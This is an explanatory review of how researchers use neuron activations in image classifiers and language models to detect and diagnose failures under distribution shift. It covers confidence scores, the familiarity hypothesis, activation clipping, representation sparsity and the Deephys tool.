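# Using neuron activations to diagnose why deep networks fail under distribution shift

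## Neurons, distribution shift and the limits of output confidence

A deep neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a stack of layers to produce an answer. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below. Training adjusts that arithmetic until the answers are correct on a large set of examples. The network then tends to do well on new inputs that resemble those examples and worse on inputs that don't, and it can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. A difference between the training data and the data a network is used on is called a distribution shift. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

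To detect or explain the resulting errors, researchers can examine the network's final probabilities or the neuron activations in its intermediate layers. Most work on individual neurons concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Related methods for language models and robot controllers usually analyze many activations together.

### One image through a small classifier

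Suppose a toy classifier sorts images into cats, dogs and trucks. A photograph of a cat enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is often the ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each coordinate of a layer's output is a neuron, or unit, and its value for a given input is its activation. In a convolutional layer, the standard kind in image networks, a unit applies the same small filter at every position in the picture and produces a map of activations, which researchers often average into one number per image.

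The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. Suppose that it has three neurons and that the cat photograph gives them activations of 2, 1 and 0. The final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these. With weights of 1.5, 1 and −1 for cat, the cat score is 3 + 1 − 0 = 4. Other weights give 1 for dog and 0 for truck. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

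p(class k) = e^(logit k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

e⁴ is about 54.6, e¹ is about 2.7 and e⁰ is 1, so the probability of cat is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. This highest probability is the network's output confidence.

Some individual neurons respond to concepts that people can recognize, though nothing guarantees that a given neuron will. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to classify scenes into 365 categories. One of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responded strongly to airplanes, although the training labels did not include airplanes. On images from a different dataset, a threshold on that unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

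### How the data can shift

Covariate shift, the mildest kind of distribution shift, changes how inputs look without changing the correct answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the same objects appear with different contrast and brightness.

Under semantic shift, inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, so the network has no correct label to give. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which must label an airplane as one or the other. Semantic shift can be hard to distinguish from a change in appearance. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) considers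 a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of a breed absent from the training data looks new but still has a correct label, while a meerkat or a house number has none.

A network can also fail when everything in the picture is familiar. In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) use Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour, so a network can score well by using colour and ignoring shape. Colour is a spurious feature here because it correlates with the right answer in training but does not determine it. Sarkar and colleagues then permute the colours among the digits, so that every colour and shape is familiar from training but the pairings are new. A network that learned to associate pink with 5 will now classify a pink 3 as a 5, possibly with great confidence.

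Researchers disagree about what a network should do when an image's appearance changes. Li and colleagues point out that designers build image networks to keep their predictions steady under such changes, which makes those predictions an odd choice for detecting them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends rejecting some changed images, on the ground that changes of appearance range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that medical training data rarely cover all the artefacts a hospital will produce. Both positions seem right for some of these changes. A detector's score therefore depends partly on which changes its evaluators decided it should reject.

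### Why confidence can mislead

If the toy network has no biases, doubling every pixel value in the cat photograph doubles the logits, because max(0, 2t) = 2 max(0, t) and each ReLU layer therefore passes the doubling on to the next. The logits go from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0), and the confidence rises from 0.94 to 0.997. Tripling the pixel values raises it to 0.9999. The confidence rises even though the scaled image contains no new information about the animal and the relative sizes of the activations are unchanged.

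Real networks do have biases, but these have a negligible effect on confidence far enough from the origin. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by an ever larger factor α moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line cannot leave a convex region and re-enter it, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region. There, the linear parts of the gaps between logits grow in proportion to α while the constants stay fixed, so the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts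 in the outer regions, which would be unusual in a trained network. Dividing all the logits by a fixed "temperature", a common way to reduce confidence, does not change this limit.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has a large caveat for images, because pixel values have a maximum and a valid image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Starting from random noise, they needed a median scaling factor of only 1.5 to push a network trained on MNIST digits to 99.9% confidence, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. But when they projected the inputs back into the valid range, the four ordinarily trained networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of them.

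Unfamiliar photographs are a fairer test than scaled noise, and measuring a detector's performance on them takes two numbers. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Hein and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on pictures of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on the house numbers. Using confidence as the detector gave an AUROC of 0.85 but an FPR95 of 0.78, which means it accepted more than three quarters of the house numbers as in-distribution.

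Training the same kind of network to assign equal probability to every class on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence, raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.98. It did not improve the AUROC on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those of CIFAR-10.

A network's confidence may still be unreliable on unfamiliar data even if the network is well calibrated on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that a network's probabilities match how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several two-class models that were all fairly well calibrated in-distribution. Away from the training data, every fully connected ReLU network gave extreme probabilities, while nonparametric Bayesian models stayed near 0.5.

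*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats the ReLU result as established but warns against extending it beyond ReLU. Outside images, inputs can also come close to the limit in practice, since a variable such as time has no maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that class probabilities reach their limiting distribution at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the time points given to the model.

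Architecture also affects how networks extrapolate. Layer Norm rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single Layer Norm keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded, however far the input lies from the training data. In small experiments on one-dimensional curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued the local trend in a straight line, while networks with one Layer Norm levelled off. However, these networks predict a quantity rather than a class, and a classifier with bounded logits can still be highly confident. For example, logits of (4, 1, 0) give the top class a softmax probability of 0.94.

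Confidence also fails on ordinary images at ordinary brightness, which is a more pressing problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, including recent convolutional networks and transformers. For confidence and three similar scores computed from the logits, the average FPR95 was over 60%. Runaway scaling cannot be the main cause of these failures. The cat-dog classifier goes wrong on the airplane because it learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have some of them.

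### Unusual, wrong, and why

People often use one warning signal for three separate purposes: to tell whether an input is unusual (OOD detection), whether the network's answer is wrong (failure detection), and what inside the network caused the error (diagnosis). A method can do well at one of these and be useless for another.

Jaeger and colleagues' main criticism of the field is that it tests whether detectors reject unusual inputs, which are not always the ones the classifier gets wrong. In their example, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears may correctly label an ape of an unseen breed, and a detector that rejects the picture then discards a correct answer. The classifier may also mislabel a typical bear, and the usual OOD protocol rewards a detector for accepting that prediction because the bear is not an outlier. They propose scoring detectors against the classifier's actual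 errors. Their preferred measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all rejection thresholds. Lower is better, and a more accurate classifier also improves it. In their comparison, plain softmax confidence performed best overall, so any detector built on activations needs to be compared with it.

AUROC measures how well a method detects unusual inputs if OOD inputs are the positive cases, and how well it detects errors if wrong answers are. One of Li and colleagues' language experiments illustrates the difference. They trained a model on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then tried to detect examples from a second dataset, SNLI. The FPR95 was above 0.95, about as bad as guessing. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, and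 the model may well have answered many of those examples correctly. A failure detector could therefore have been right to accept them.

Models can also be uncertain about in-distribution images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that models are much less certain about these photographs, which is reasonable because more than one label fits. Scores based on uncertainty separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

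Diagnosis needs tools beyond output confidence, such as probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations without changing the network. The idea goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). If a probe can predict a digit's colour from the activations of the penultimate layer, that layer contains information about the colour, but the network may not use it when choosing an answer.

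Ablation tests whether a network uses part of its activity by removing or overwriting that part and measuring how the output changes. Bau and colleagues did this to their scene classifier by forcing chosen units to output zero, with no retraining. Removing the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The network therefore relied on those units to recognize ski resorts in familiar images, but this doesn't establish whether the same units cause its failures on shifted ones.

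### Where the approach came from

The practice of asking what a single unit responds to comes from neurophysiology. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel spent hours in 1958 recording from one cell in a cat's visual cortex that stayed silent whatever spots of light they showed it. When they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it, the cell fired rapidly. It was responding to the thin moving shadow of the slide's edge rather than to the dot, and it fired for lines at that angle and few others. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compare *Network Dissection*, their method for matching units in image networks with visual concepts, to the way neuroscientists study such cells. The name Deephys is short for "deep electrophysiology".

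One line of engineering work began with the failures of output confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, a method designed to let a classifier reject objects of unknown classes and "fooling" images, which look like nothing to a person but still get near-certain answers. OpenMax uses the whole pattern of class scores, whereas confidence is a single number. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the hammerhead score and, more weakly, the scores for other sharks and whales. An artificial image built to maximise the hammerhead score usually doesn't raise those related scores in the same way.

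For each class, OpenMax averages the score patterns of the training images that the network classified correctly. It measures how far those images lie from their class average and fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances to estimate how far is extreme. For a new image, it compares the pattern with the averages for the ten highest-scoring classes, lowers the scores of classes whose average is too far away, and transfers the amount removed to an extra class, "unknown". It rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the top probability is too low. OpenMax works on logits, the class scores just before the softmax, although Bendale and Boult call this layer "penultimate".

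The test of OpenMax used 80,000 images: 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 from categories absent from the network's training data and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of them correctly than softmax confidence did with its best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points. It did less well when a new class resembled a familiar one. For example, an unfamiliar species of shark produces nearly the same pattern of scores as a familiar species, so its distance from the class average can be too small to trigger a rejection.

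## How activations change on unfamiliar inputs

Most new objects produce lower class scores than familiar ones, and detectors that use the scores rely on this difference, although an unfamiliar shark can score much like a familiar one. The scores might drop because the network contains units that respond to novelty and lower them, or because the units that respond to familiar things are less active.

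Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that missing activity explains most of the drop. They propose that a score-based detector works because familiar features are absent from the image, and that the network may not represent the new features at all.

Outlier detection works well on ordinary tables of measurements. In Ronald Fisher's classic data on iris flowers, for example, setosa has much shorter petals than the other two species, so a program trained only on those two could pick out a setosa by its measurements. Researchers applied the same approach to the activations of deep networks, but the results were disappointing. In 2021, Sagar Vaze and colleagues found that they could detect new kinds of objects about as well by checking whether a well-trained classifier's largest logit was low.

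### From missing features to low scores

Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the penultimate layer. Suppose that each neuron outputs a positive number when some pattern is in the image and zero when it isn't. Neurons whose patterns are associated with a class tend to get positive weights for that class. An object from an unknown class has fewer of these patterns, so fewer positive terms enter the sum and the logit is lower. If this happens for every known class, the largest logit is lower too.

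In the toy classifier, activations of (2, 1, 0) gave logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. If an unfamiliar animal activates the same neurons half as strongly, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0. The largest logit halves, but the softmax confidence falls only from 0.94 to 0.74, because softmax depends on the gaps between logits, not their overall level. This may be why the largest logit beat softmax confidence, usually by a small margin, in all five of Dietterich and Guyer's comparisons.

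Training encourages large activations on familiar images. The usual loss function is low only when the probability of the correct class is close to 1, which requires that class's logit to be much larger than the others. Stronger activations are one way to widen that gap. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this as a reason why unfamiliar images often have a smaller activation norm (the square root of the sum of the squared activations).

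Several groups have seen this pattern in plots of the penultimate layer, where known classes form clusters away from the centre and new classes gather near it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this pattern to build a detector that locates the centre of the OOD activations and flags images whose activations are close to it.

A short vector could come from slightly weaker activity everywhere or from fewer strongly active neurons. To find out which, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images of the six known classes averaged about 10 activations above 1, and images of the four new classes averaged about 6. The new classes also had fewer activations above every other threshold except the lowest.

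### Blurring the object

The missing activity in these counts may have nothing to do with the object, since new classes may also come with new backgrounds. Dietterich and Guyer addressed this with photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, which includes an outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, such as birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven, such as cats, cars and sofas. Only 3,794 photographs were usable, so they added about 295,000 ImageNet pictures of matching classes to the training data.

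One method compared each neuron's activation on a familiar test image with its activation on a copy in which only the object was heavily blurred. If the two activations differ, the neuron must depend at least partly on the object. The method can miss neurons that respond only to the object's outline, because the blur leaves the outline intact.

They then averaged each neuron's change over the images of a class. They called the neuron a presence feature for that class if blurring lowered its activation by more than 0.02 on average, and an absence feature if blurring raised it by more than 0.02. A ReLU network can build an absence feature by subtracting an activation from a large positive bias. Each neuron also has a positive or negative weight for the class, so there are four types of feature.

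The table shows how these types behave. Its last column is for image 838, which shows a new class and had the lowest maximum logit of all. Dietterich and Guyer multiplied each neuron's weight by its activation to get its contribution to the logit, then subtracted this from the neuron's average contribution on familiar images. Adding up the differences within each type shows how much of the drop in the logit came from that type.

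| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Effect of blurring on the logit | Share of the drop for image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Lowers it | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Lowers it | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Raises it | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Raises it | 0.130 |

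The four numbers sum to 7.526, and positive presence features account for 83% of that, so the logit was low mainly because neurons that usually support the class did not respond to the object.

Image 838 is an extreme case, but the same explanation applies to the other new images. Across all 857 new images, positive presence features explained nearly all the variation in the largest logit. In the new images with the highest logits, these features contributed more than they do in an average familiar image. A detector based on the largest logit accepts these images by mistake. Such mistakes are common on this dataset, where the largest logit is a poor detector and separated new classes from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.67.

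### Testing the hypothesis

One of three predictions Dietterich and Guyer derived was that the largest logit should outperform the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the class averages. The Mahalanobis method weights neurons the same way for every class, whereas each logit gives most weight to the neurons that matter for its own class. The largest logit had an AUROC of 0.88 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.60 for the Mahalanobis distance, and 0.73 compared with 0.52 on ImageNet with new classes that were hard to tell from the old.

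Later work makes this evidence look weaker. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested detectors on photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, using the standard threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images. With one vision transformer, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance accepted 31.3% of the unfamiliar photographs. With SwinV2, a more accurate classifier, it accepted 58.2%. They traced much of the problem to activation norms, which vary widely in SwinV2 even among familiar images. Scaling every activation vector to length 1 before measuring the distance improved detection consistently across 44 models, and the lowest false acceptance rate at the standard threshold (FPR95) was 18.4%. So the poor Mahalanobis scores in Dietterich and Guyer's test may come from the way their networks scale activations, not from a lack of useful information in the neurons that don't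 affect the logits.

The hypothesis also implies that hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by replacing the familiar PASCAL images with blurred copies and leaving the new ones unchanged. The AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, which is barely better than guessing. Such a detector would raise false alarms whenever something blocks the view of a familiar object.

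Finally, they predicted that training on extra classes would help, because it would produce more informative features. They picked ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100 and used the other 80 as additional training classes, which they ignored when computing the detection score. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89. Some neurons had become more specialized. With ten training classes, every neuron was active on at least 20% of familiar test images, but with ninety, five neurons were active on 2% or less.

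Training on extra classes is useful, but it does little to distinguish the hypothesis from the alternatives, since 80 extra classes would presumably also help a network that did represent novelty. The more important result is that the new classes still activated fewer neurons than the known ones after the extra training.

Dietterich and Guyer compare this with a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats grew up almost blind to lines at the other angle. When an experimenter held a rod upright and shook it, a cat from the vertical group chased it while a cat from the horizontal group ignored it. Their responses reversed when the rod was horizontal. A network may likewise have no unit for a feature that never varied in its training data.

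### When nothing familiar is missing

A detector that measures only familiar features should fail on an image that has all of them plus something new. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a photograph with one familiar and one novel object will get a high maximum logit. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. They also expect that an attacker could easily hide a novel object by raising the logit of some class.

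*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) bases a new method on this objection. A small defect on an otherwise normal object, for example, removes few familiar features, so the network's activations may look normal if it never learned to encode the defect.

The detector adds two scores. The familiarity score is the distance from the image's activations to those of the two nearest training images. The novelty score measures how much of the input the network did not use. To compute it, the detector uses a B-cos network, whose whole calculation for a given image reduces to a single linear transformation. That transformation yields a kind of picture of the parts of the input that the network responded to. The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this picture and the real input, so it is high when much of the input is missing from the picture.

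Across eight benchmarks, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method, and on the harder benchmarks it cut missed anomalies by up to 40%. On a dataset of small visual defects, it scored 0.893, while PatchCore, which compares images patch by patch, scored 0.991. It seems that summarizing activations over a whole image can lose detectable novelty.

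### Clipping abnormally strong activations

The familiarity hypothesis concerns activations that are too weak, but in *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found some that were too strong. They took a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, and averaged the activation of each unit in its penultimate layer over a dataset. On ImageNet pictures, the averages were nearly the same for every unit. They then used plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, filtered to exclude ImageNet classes. On these, the averages varied much more, and some units had sharp peaks. A few such units can raise a logit enough to make the network confident about an object from a class it was not trained on.

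The remedy, also called ReAct, replaces every penultimate activation x with min(x, c), where c is a fixed ceiling. Sun and colleagues set c at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, which was 1.00 for this network. They then computed the logits as usual and classified images with low energy scores as OOD. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all classes. For the toy classifier's cat, it is log(58.3), or about 4.1.

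Clipping cut the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. FPR95 fell most on iNaturalist, from 55.7% to 20.4%, and least on texture images, from 53.7% to 47.3%. Classification accuracy dropped from 75.1% to 73.8%. A user can avoid this loss of accuracy by using the unclipped activations to classify the images that the detector accepts.

The results depend on where the ceiling is set. The FPR95 was 44.6% with the ceiling at the 99th percentile and 41.5% at the 80th. At the 65th percentile it rose to 74.6%, worse than with no clipping, presumably because a ceiling that low also removes the differences between familiar images.

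Sun and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. Clipping a neuron's activation x at a ceiling c removes any excess over c, or max(x − c, 0). They modelled familiar activations as a bell curve with its negative values set to zero, and OOD activations as a similar curve with a longer right tail. The average amount removed grows with the curve's spread and the length of its right tail, so OOD activations lose more. Under a mild condition on the weights, OOD logits do too. Sun and colleagues assume the longer tail, so their model doesn't explain where it comes from.

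Sun and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activation using its mean and variance over the training data. If those statistics are wrong for a new kind of input, the rescaled activation may be much too large. When the researchers recomputed the statistics on a batch of iNaturalist images, the peaks disappeared and the AUROC reached 0.996, compared with 0.962 with clipping and 0.900 without it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test requires knowing in advance which images are OOD, and normalizing two groups of images differently could itself make them easier to separate. Networks with two other kinds of normalization also showed erratic activations on OOD images, and clipping helped them too, so batch normalization can't be the whole cause.

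Later tests were less favourable to clipping. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a recipe that maximizes accuracy. Adding ReAct to the energy score lowered its average AUROC on six OOD datasets from 0.945 to 0.935. They also found that the best ceiling differed from one OOD dataset to another, which makes it hard to choose one without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

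### Fewer active units and a few extreme ones

An unfamiliar image can have a shorter activation vector than a familiar one and still produce the abnormally strong activations reported in ReAct. In a layer of ten neurons, for example, a familiar image might activate every neuron at 1, giving a vector with a norm of √10, or about 3.2. An unfamiliar image might activate one neuron at 3 and the rest at 0, giving a norm of 3. The unfamiliar image then has the shorter vector and fewer active neurons, but also the strongest single activation.

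Suppose that one class gives a weight of 1 to every neuron and another gives a weight of 3 to the extreme neuron alone. The familiar image then has a logit of 10 for the first class, and the unfamiliar image has a logit of 9 for the second. Clipping activations at 1 leaves the familiar image's logit at 10 and reduces the unfamiliar image's to 3.

It is less clear whether real networks behave like this. In Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 network, new classes had fewer activations than known classes even above high thresholds, so there was no sign of extra extreme activations. Sun and colleagues saw their peaks in a different network, trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, their method lowered the FPR95 only from 35.6% to 32.9%, as one would expect if extreme activations are less of a problem there. The two findings may differ mostly because they come from different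 networks.

The peaks might also partly reflect the subject matter of the test sets. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so averaging over all of them evens out differences between units. A dataset full of plants would activate leaf-detecting units often and raise their averages, even if no single image produced an abnormal activation. Averages over a dataset cannot show whether a peak comes from frequent normal activations or from abnormal ones.

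Unfamiliar inputs do not always produce shorter activation vectors. Wang and colleagues found larger activations on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, both for CIFAR-10 and for a dataset of bird species. But Müller and Hein argue that this does not hold generally, and they attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks trained for too long. In SwinV2, norms vary so much between and within familiar classes that a short vector is only weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Black or single-colour images often produce small activations, which is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis.

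How activations change also depends on the depth of the layer. Wang and colleagues recorded the largest activation after each of four successive blocks of a network they had trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. For images from the other six classes, activations in the early blocks were similar to those for familiar test images, and differences appeared only in later blocks. This may be because early layers respond to edges and textures, which all these photographs share. Activations for pictures of house numbers differed greatly from those for familiar images in the early blocks, but less in the later ones. A detector that uses only the penultimate layer would miss much of that difference. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* addresses this by choosing the block whose norm best separates familiar images from artificial outliers made from them.

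Activations can also change in their pattern and not only in their strength. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, averaged the penultimate activations of 100 images of a concept and divided by the total, so that the numbers summed to 1. They did the same for each test image and compared the two patterns using the KL divergence:

KL(P, Q) = sum over neurons of P(j) log(P(j) / Q(j))

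P is the pattern for the test image and Q is the pattern for the concept. The result is zero if they match and grows as they diverge. Because both patterns sum to 1, the overall strength of the activations does not affect the result.

In two ImageNet classifiers, pictures of cats, dogs and cars produced activations fairly close to the average for their class. Activations for microscopy images and for rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, were much less consistent within each group, although each group looks coherent to a person. The microscopy and rangoli images may be more varied than a set of cat photographs, so unfamiliarity is not the only possible explanation.

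Ponde and colleagues also found that activations for road scenes from Turkey departed from a pattern built on road scenes from India, while activations for images of standing cats fitted a pattern built on sleeping cats about as well as those for other sleeping cats did. Neither result shows whether the change in country or posture affected the networks' answers.

### Sparser activations in language models

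Inputs to a language model can be unfamiliar or difficult in many ways, and the change is rarely as clear-cut as a new class of object. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied how evenly activity spreads across units as questions get harder. They used the last hidden state, which is the final layer's activation vector at the prompt's last token (word or word fragment), from which the model predicts the next token.

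Their main measure is Top-k Energy. To compute it, square every activation, add up the squares of the largest k% by absolute value, and divide by the sum of all the squares:

Top-k Energy = (sum of squares of the largest k%) / (sum of all squares)

For the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), the squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1. The top quarter is the single value 3, so the Top-25% Energy is 9/12, or 0.75. For (2, 2, 2, 2) it is 4/16, or 0.25. A high value means a few units account for most of the energy, and Jin and colleagues call such a vector sparse. Multiplying all the activations by the same number does not change the measure, so it does not depend on the norm. In the ten-neuron example above, the Top-10% Energy is 0.1 for the familiar image and 1 for the unfamiliar one.

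They raised the difficulty in four ways:

- MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the last hidden state became steadily sparser from the easiest level to the hardest, with correlations above 0.89 in size on three measures of sparsity.
- For multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, they increased the number of options from 10 to 15 and then 20 by adding plausible wrong answers. Sparsity rose at each step in nearly every subject.
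- They gave models a passage that contradicted what the models had presumably learned, such as a definition of an equation as a statement that nine expressions are equal. Top-5% Energy was about 0.06 higher than with a true passage. Models with around 70 billion parameters showed the same effect.
- They kept a question fixed and lengthened the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The final layers became sparser, while the middle layers barely changed.

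The tests overlap somewhat, since extra answer options also make the prompt longer, and length alone seems to increase sparsity.

Jin and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from training. They built an artificial set of facts governed by rules of the form "if x is related to y in one way, and y to z in another, then x is related to z in a third", and trained small language models from scratch on some of the facts. In the largest model, Top-5% Energy rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 over the first 1,300 steps, as accuracy rose from near chance to over 60%. Top-5% Energy then fell back to about 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed at around 75%. They interpret this as the model first concentrating on a few useful features and later spreading what it has learned over many. In their view, activations on unfamiliar inputs stay sparse because this spreading is incomplete for those inputs.

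The rise and fall is clear, but it doesn't establish that interpretation. If only familiar inputs spread out, the gap between them and harder inputs should widen during the second phase. Jin and colleagues report that between steps 1,500 and 2,500, after that phase had begun, Top-5% Energy fell by 0.68 percentage points on memorized facts and by 0.73 on the hardest unseen ones. The gap stayed at about half a percentage point, and the smaller models had almost no gap.

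There is also a mathematical argument, based on a simplified model in which early sparsity comes from weight decay, a training rule that shrinks a network's weights. But sparsity also rose in the small language models, which were trained without weight decay. The argument guarantees an early fall in average activation and a later rise only under separate conditions, so it does not prove that both will happen in one training run.

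The trend is weak for single inputs. On about 10,000 mathematics problems with finer difficulty scores, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 in a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.27 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Difficulty therefore accounts for under 2% of the variation in the first model and about 7% in the second. The much higher correlation on MATH-500 probably comes from averaging over many problems at each level. Jin and colleagues still use individual values to choose worked examples whose sparsity matches that of the question. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.6% with this method and 75.2% with an existing way of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

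The pattern also depends on the layer and the prompt. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation changed sign, to −0.09. The main tests prompted models to answer immediately because the pattern was less stable when they reasoned in writing first, which current models usually do.

Despite the paper's title, most of its tests vary how difficult the problems are, not how far they are from the training data. A model can find a competition problem hard even after training on thousands like it, and an easy sum in a strange notation can be far from anything in its training set. Outside researchers can't measure that distance directly because the companies that train the models don't publish the data.

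One small test in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar text. Jin and colleagues asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model what colour mangoes are on the inside, and varied only the text before the question. Top-5% Energy was 0.57 after a relevant sentence about bananas, 0.60 after a false sentence about bananas, and 0.76 after a single random word, such as "Promotion". The question was equally easy each time and the random word made the prompt shorter, so neither question difficulty nor prompt length explains the increase.

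## Comparing what each neuron responds to before and after the shift

Top-k Energy and the activation norm each reduce a whole layer to one number, which can show that an input is unusual but not which features the network detected in it. To identify those features, researchers check which images activate each neuron most.

Sarkar and colleagues built Deephys to compare, side by side, what each neuron responds to in a familiar dataset and a shifted one. They borrow the ideas of tuning and invariance from neurophysiology. A neuron's tuning is which inputs it responds to most, and its invariance is which changes to an input leave its response the same.

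The network's weights stay fixed, so each neuron computes the same function on both datasets, and any change in its top images comes from the data. The comparison is still informative because the training images can leave it unclear what a neuron detects. In Coloured MNIST, where every training 5 is pink, a neuron that responds to 5s could be detecting the shape or the colour, and looking at more training images won't show which.

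### How Deephys works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both datasets through the trained network and record the activation of every penultimate neuron for every image.
2. Divide each neuron's activations by its highest activation on the in-distribution data. The strongest familiar image now has a value of 1, so a user can compare neurons that have very different ranges. Both datasets share the same divisor, because scaling each by its own maximum would hide an overall weakening.
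3. For each neuron, display the images that activate it most in each dataset.
4. Pick a single error, or a pair of categories that the network confuses, and inspect the neurons involved.

Sarkar and colleagues shifted a dataset of coloured digits by permuting the colours. A neuron that detects pink responds most to pink 5s in the training data and, for example, to pink 3s in the shifted data. A neuron that detects the shape of a 5 responds most to 5s in both datasets, though their colours differ. A user who sees the pink 3s can conclude that the first neuron depends on colour, which they could not tell from the training images alone.

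Penultimate layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons, too many to inspect by eye. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also use two scores to quantify how each neuron changes. Both start from the neuron's average activation for each category, computed separately on the two datasets:

novelty score = highest in-distribution average − highest OOD average (or 0 if this is negative)

spurious score = 1 − |ρ|

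Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares how two lists rank the categories and ignores the sizes of the numbers. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

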